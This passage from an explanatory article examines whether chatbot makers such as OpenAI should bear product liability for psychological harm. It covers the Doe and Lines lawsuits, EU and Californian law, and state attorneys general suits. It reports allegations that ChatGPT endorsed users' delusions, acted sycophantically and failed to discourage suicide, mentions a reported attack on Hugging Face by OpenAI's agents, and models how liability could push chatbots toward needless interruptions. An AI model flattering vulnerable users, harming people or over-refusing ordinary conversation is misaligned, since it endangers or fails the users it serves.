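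OpenAI had suspended the account on April 8, the day before Doe sued, so Judge Kahn's order only stopped it from lifting the suspension, though Doe's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had done in less than one business day what OpenAI had refused to do for months. Kahn was dealing with one account, a known danger and a period of about three weeks, and didn't need to decide whether ChatGPT was a product. Lines wants permanent rules for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI's software would have to find the dangerous conversations by itself.

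Doe's case also suggests that relying on human review is risky. She alleges that an automated system deactivated the account in August 2025 and that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored it the next day, although the logs named people the man was targeting.

### Would liability make chatbots safer?

Plaintiffs' lawyers expect liability to slow the industry down. Tech Justice Law hoped the 2025 ruling in *Garcia* would force Silicon Valley to "pump the brakes". In Tech Justice Law's press release about Lines, Matthew Bergman said that OpenAI had used Lines's trust "to intensify engagement rather than protect him".

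In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that product liability lawsuits may cost more than they achieve when a product sells widely, because regulation and the fear of losing customers often make such products safe already. The argument is weaker for chatbots. Regulators have only just begun to set rules for them, and although a customer can read about a car's brakes before buying it, a healthy person has no easy way to find out how a chatbot would respond to him in a manic episode.

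The threat of liability may already have improved testing. OpenAI published its August 2025 post about the weaknesses of its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Within about two months, and before any court had ruled, it had retrained ChatGPT to handle delusions and mania better. Bad publicity and honest concern probably contributed too, so nobody can tell how much the lawsuits achieved. Still, a ruling might add less than the suits already have.

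### Would chatbots become too cautious?

Free-speech groups predict that makers facing liability will censor their chatbots. A simple model shows why that might happen. Suppose that missing a real crisis does 100 units of harm and interrupting a healthy user does 5. If *p* is the chance that a user is in crisis, *m* the cost of a miss and *c* the cost of a needless interruption, interrupting is worthwhile when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* is above *c*/(*m* + *c*). A company bears only part of these costs, and the law changes which part. The numbers here are invented:

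| Whose costs | Missed crisis | Needless interruption | Interrupt when the chance of a crisis exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| A maker with no liability | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| A maker that pays for every missed crisis | 100 | 1 | 1% |

A chatbot maker that faces full liability interrupts conversations too often, because few people sue over a conversation that was needlessly cut short. Critics are therefore right about the direction of the effect, but they tend to leave out that a maker with no liability interrupts too rarely.

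The last row also exaggerates what California law would do. A maker is not liable for every missed crisis, and under the risk-benefit test it can argue that needless interruptions are a drawback of the safer design. Jurors might still give those interruptions too little weight, because they see the injured plaintiff in court but not the annoyed users. Overcaution would do less harm if makers responded with a short check rather than a shutdown.

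Lonely users could lose something that matters to them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested and asked for it back, though only a tiny share of users were still choosing it when the company later retired it. The MIT trial doesn't settle whether chatbots relieve loneliness.

Clinicians have reason to worry both about restricting chatbots and about leaving them as they are. A chatbot may be the only thing a person talks to at night, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas described a patient whose evenings with one may have been hindering his treatment. Tech Justice Law claims that users mistake GPT-4o for a professional. In support, it cites *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, a 2025 paper by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues that drew on practitioners' views. A chatbot that stayed warm but stopped endorsing delusions would satisfy most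 of these concerns. The greater danger is that a cautious legal department would find it simpler to ban emotional subjects.

### Small companies and open-weight models

Liability would burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million judgment is trivial for OpenAI, but for a company with 100,000 users it is $50 per user, before the cost of lawyers and experts. Small companies also can't hire 170 clinicians. They could share tests or buy a ready-made classifier, and a court might accept that as reasonable care, but a company's size doesn't matter under strict liability.

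Developers who release open weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a model, can't monitor conversations, add a crisis line to someone else's app or recall downloaded copies. If anyone can remove a safeguard, a jury might ask why the developer released the model at all. The developer could answer that whoever removed the safeguard created the danger, or that a business running the model for the public was better placed to prevent the harm. Courts would probably accept those arguments more readily for a general model than for one the developer had trained to act as a companion. But the more liability depends on control, the more reason a company has to release the weights and let others run the chatbot.

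### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already settles the product question in Europe by including software in its definition of a product. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. In the preamble, lawmakers specified that software counts as a product even when people use it through the cloud, so a European in Lines's position wouldn't have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a service. But they also wrote that information isn't a product, so OpenAI could still make a version of the mushroom-book argument.

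The directive covers medically recognized harm to psychological health, and a maker can't escape it through its terms of use. Claimants must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules help them with all but the damage:

- A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
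- Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that kind of defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut each presumption, and OpenAI would surely argue that a suicide attempt is also typical of bipolar disorder. The directive is more favorable to makers than California law in one respect, since a court can't find a product defective solely because a better version came out later.

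It is stricter about updates. A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, but that must be true for the whole time it controlled the product. OpenAI controlled GPT-4o from launch to retirement, so showing that the defect couldn't have been discovered in May 2024 wouldn't be enough.

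Chatbots on the market before December 9 remain under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after that date can bring an older product under the new rules. Because models change every few months, that exception may soon cover most of the market. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a company that uses a free model to attract business is not exempt.

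According to Drug & Device Law Blog (2026), only three member states had finished writing the directive into national law by September. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) identifies them as Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Injured users in other member states may have to wait, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has adopted it.

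European politicians are also arguing over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament on the objection that liability hurts innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is good but imperfect, because the sympathy that makes a chatbot appealing also makes it dangerous, while exploding has nothing to do with what makes a charger useful.

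### American laws and the state lawsuits

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it, though OpenAI could dispute this.

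The law requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and to publish its details. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without proving that a chatbot is a product.

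SB 243 took effect too late for Lines and wouldn't have covered much of what he describes. It has no rule about delusions. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. But Lines, who thought he was Jesus, allegedly came to believe that the chatbot was God, a belief few reasonable people would have formed.

The federal AI LEAD Act would go further by classifying AI systems as products and allowing claims for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Arnold & Porter called its passage uncertain in early 2026, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In its March 2026 policy framework, quoted by Rinkerman, the White House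 instead called for a federal law to prevent "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations". The wording of such a law would determine whether it also blocked injury suits like Lines's.

State governments are suing OpenAI mainly over what it told the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and in them the states chiefly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, and they cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. Many of the other allegations concern children and their data.

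These suits can succeed even if Lines loses on the product question, because consumer-protection laws generally cover services as well as goods. A free-speech defense is also weaker against them, because they mainly target OpenAI's own statements and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The Florida Attorney General is suing under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which allows higher penalties when a company willfully victimizes people with disabilities.

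California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That claim has little to do with conversations like Lines's. The other nine suits are closer to his and may change ChatGPT before his does. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and a similar settlement with OpenAI could include rules on warnings or crisis responses years before a jury hears Lines's case.
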